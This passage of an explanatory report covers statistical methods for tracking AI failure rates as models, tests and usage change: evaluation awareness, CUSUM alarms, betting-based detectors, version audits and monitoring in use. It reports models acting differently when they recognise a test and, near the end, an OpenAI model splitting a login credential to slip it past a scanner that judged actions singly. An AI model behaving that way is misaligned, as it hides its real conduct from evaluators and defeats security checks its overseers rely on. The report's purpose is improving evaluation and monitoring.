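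Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence, but their results differ. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that adding or removing remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found only a limited effect in open models and another that found awareness raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. It also describes an experiment where training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, even though they never mentioned a test. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the task, so testers can't assume there is no effect or use a standard figure to correct for it.

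A larger sample doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in real use, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of the test queries. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.1%, so 10,000 queries will produce about ten failures and an interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%, well below the true rate in use. A million queries would only narrow the interval around 0.1%.

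The tester can compare results from the most test-like queries with those from the most realistic ones. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* when measuring changes caused by further training, and found no sign that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped the results, but could not rule it out. Kaplan also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

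### Changes in the surroundings

A failure rate also depends on what people send to the model. Suppose a model always fails on one query in 10,000 and never on the others. Its failure rate in a random test is 0.01%. If someone then publishes one of the failing queries, and copies of it grow to 1% of traffic, the failure rate rises to about 1% even though the model hasn't changed.

Attackers improve too. A stronger version of Shade succeeded in computer-use scenarios where Opus 4.5 had earlier resisted every attempt. The earlier result was correct for the attacker Anthropic had at the time.

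Other AI systems can also change a model's surroundings. In the publishing case that OpenAI described, the model posted its work to a public contest in training a small language model quickly, and several contestants used it. When Prime Intellect later evaluated Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the same contest, Opus found the post, built on it and credited it. Its result therefore depended partly on the post by OpenAI's model, and the same evaluation a few weeks earlier could have come out differently.

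### The average so far and the rate now

Suppose a tester has run 10,000 trials without a failure when the model's failure rate jumps to 1%. Another 500 trials will contain about five failures. Pooling all the trials gives an estimate of 5 in 10,500, or about 0.05%, which is one-twentieth of the current rate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.015% to 0.11%, far below the current rate. The last 500 trials alone give an estimate of 1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.3%.

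An anytime-valid method doesn't solve this problem. Some confidence sequences stay valid when the failure rate drifts, but they then cover the average rate over the trials so far. In this example that average is about 0.05%, so the interval is correct but doesn't indicate the risk on the next trial.

The bet against a 1% failure rate has the same limitation. After 10,000 clean trials, a stake that started at 1 has grown to about 10³⁹. Five failures in the next 500 trials reduce it only to about 10³⁶. The tester still has overwhelming evidence that the rate wasn't 1% on every trial, even though the current rate is 1%.

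### A CUSUM by hand

To notice a change, the tester needs a method that doesn't let a long clean record outweigh recent failures. The best-known is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, here 0.1% and 1%, and keeps a running score:

- after a failure, add ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.30
- after a clean trial, subtract ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905
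- if the score falls below zero, set it back to zero
- raise an alarm when the score reaches 5

These are the logarithms of the multipliers in Wald's test, with the signs reversed so that failures raise the score. The important difference is the reset to zero. Because of it, the score after 10,000 clean trials is the same as at the start, so those trials can't offset later failures.

Suppose the rate then jumps to 1%, and failures occur at trials 10,120, 10,210 and 10,290.

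| Trial | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | clean | 0 |
| 10,120 | failure | 2.30 |
| 10,209 | clean, the 89th in a row | 1.50 |
| 10,210 | failure | 3.80 |
| 10,289 | clean, the 79th in a row | 3.08 |
| 10,290 | failure | 5.39 (alarm) |

The alarm comes 290 trials after the change, when the pooled estimate is still 0.03%. With these settings, the average delay after a jump to 1% is about 350 trials. If the rate stays at the acceptable 0.1%, a false alarm occurs about once in 50,000 trials. Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but the delay longer.

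CUSUM in this form needs two exact rates, but *E-detectors* (2022) proposes a more general method built from the betting stakes described earlier. The tester starts a new stake of 1 before every trial, in case the change happens then, and adds up the current values of all the stakes. While the failure rate is acceptable, no stake grows on average, so after t trials the total is at most t on average. If the tester raises the alarm when the total reaches 50,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least 50,000 trials on average.

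This guarantee holds for every acceptable rate, and the method also works for scores that aren't pass or fail. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes mixing several detectors, each suited to a different size of change, for cases where the tester doesn't know how bad the new rate might be.

### Comparing two versions

A developer who knows when the model changed can compare the versions before and after. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024), both versions answer the same prompts, and an automatic scorer rates each answer from 0 to 1. A small neural network learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of each version, then bets on the next pair of scores. As in the earlier betting test, the tester declares a change when the stake reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

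The test also has a tolerance setting, which lets the developer ignore differences too small to matter. This setting shrinks the stake slightly on every prompt, so only a larger difference can make the stake grow.

Richter and colleagues tested the method on three open models whose safety training they had deliberately damaged. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

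The method is less suited to rare failures. The network's bets have a fixed maximum size, so a single prompt can't quite double the stake. For the stake to reach 20, the two versions' scores must therefore differ on at least five prompts. If an update introduces a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts and changes nothing else, the test needs at least 5,000 prompts on average.

Kaplan adds two checks that any such comparison could use. In a *null test*, the tester compares two samples from the same version and should find no difference beyond chance. Second, when a comparison of two versions finds no change, the tester reports how large a change the comparison could have missed. Kaplan's example is a study in which the misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 4,000 trials per version, by the formula for comparing two rates.

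The model's settings matter as much as the sample size. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved as if it had seen only correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With it off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the share grew. An audit in the default setting could therefore pass a model that fails once a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

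### Which precautions cover which changes

| Precaution | Within a run | Between versions | Between test and use | In the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | No | Partly | No | No |
| Retesting after each change | If the test runs are long enough | Yes, for known changes | No | If the queries and attacks are new |
| Time windows | No | Yes, after a delay | Only with data from use | Only with data from use |
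| Monitoring in use | If it follows whole runs | Yes, after a delay | Yes | Yes, after a delay |

A fixed version name lets the tester and the user refer to the same model, but they rely on the provider not to change the model behind it. Of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring study, 34 affected open models, whose published parameters might lead users to expect stability. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Users who run an open model on their own computers can keep its parameters, instructions and surrounding program fixed.

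Retesting works when the tester knows that something has changed. Changes to instructions, reasoning settings, memory handling and server software should all prompt a retest. Since its problems in spring 2026, Anthropic has run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and has had more of its staff use the public version. Outside users can run cheap hourly checks to find out when to retest a model they don't control.

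With a time window, a report uses only recent trials and gives their dates. A short window shows changes quickly but supports only a weak claim. With no failures, the last 500 trials give an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, and the last 10,000 give 0.03% if the model's behaviour didn't change during them. Where trials are expensive, the window may have to be so long that it mixes old behaviour with new.

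Of these precautions, only monitoring in use can address all four kinds of change, because it records the model's behaviour with real users. But it finds failures after they happen, and only if someone recognises them. In one of OpenAI's cases, the model split a login credential into two pieces to get it past a scanner, so a monitor that judged each action separately could have missed the evasion. OpenAI's newer monitor reads the whole run and can pause it.

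Anthropic's privacy rules, which limit when engineers can read users' conversations, also slowed its investigation in 2025. The delay in detecting a change depends on how many runs someone checks. With 100 checked runs a week, the CUSUM above would take about three and a half weeks on average to detect a jump to 1%, and the model would keep failing at the new rate in the unchecked runs.
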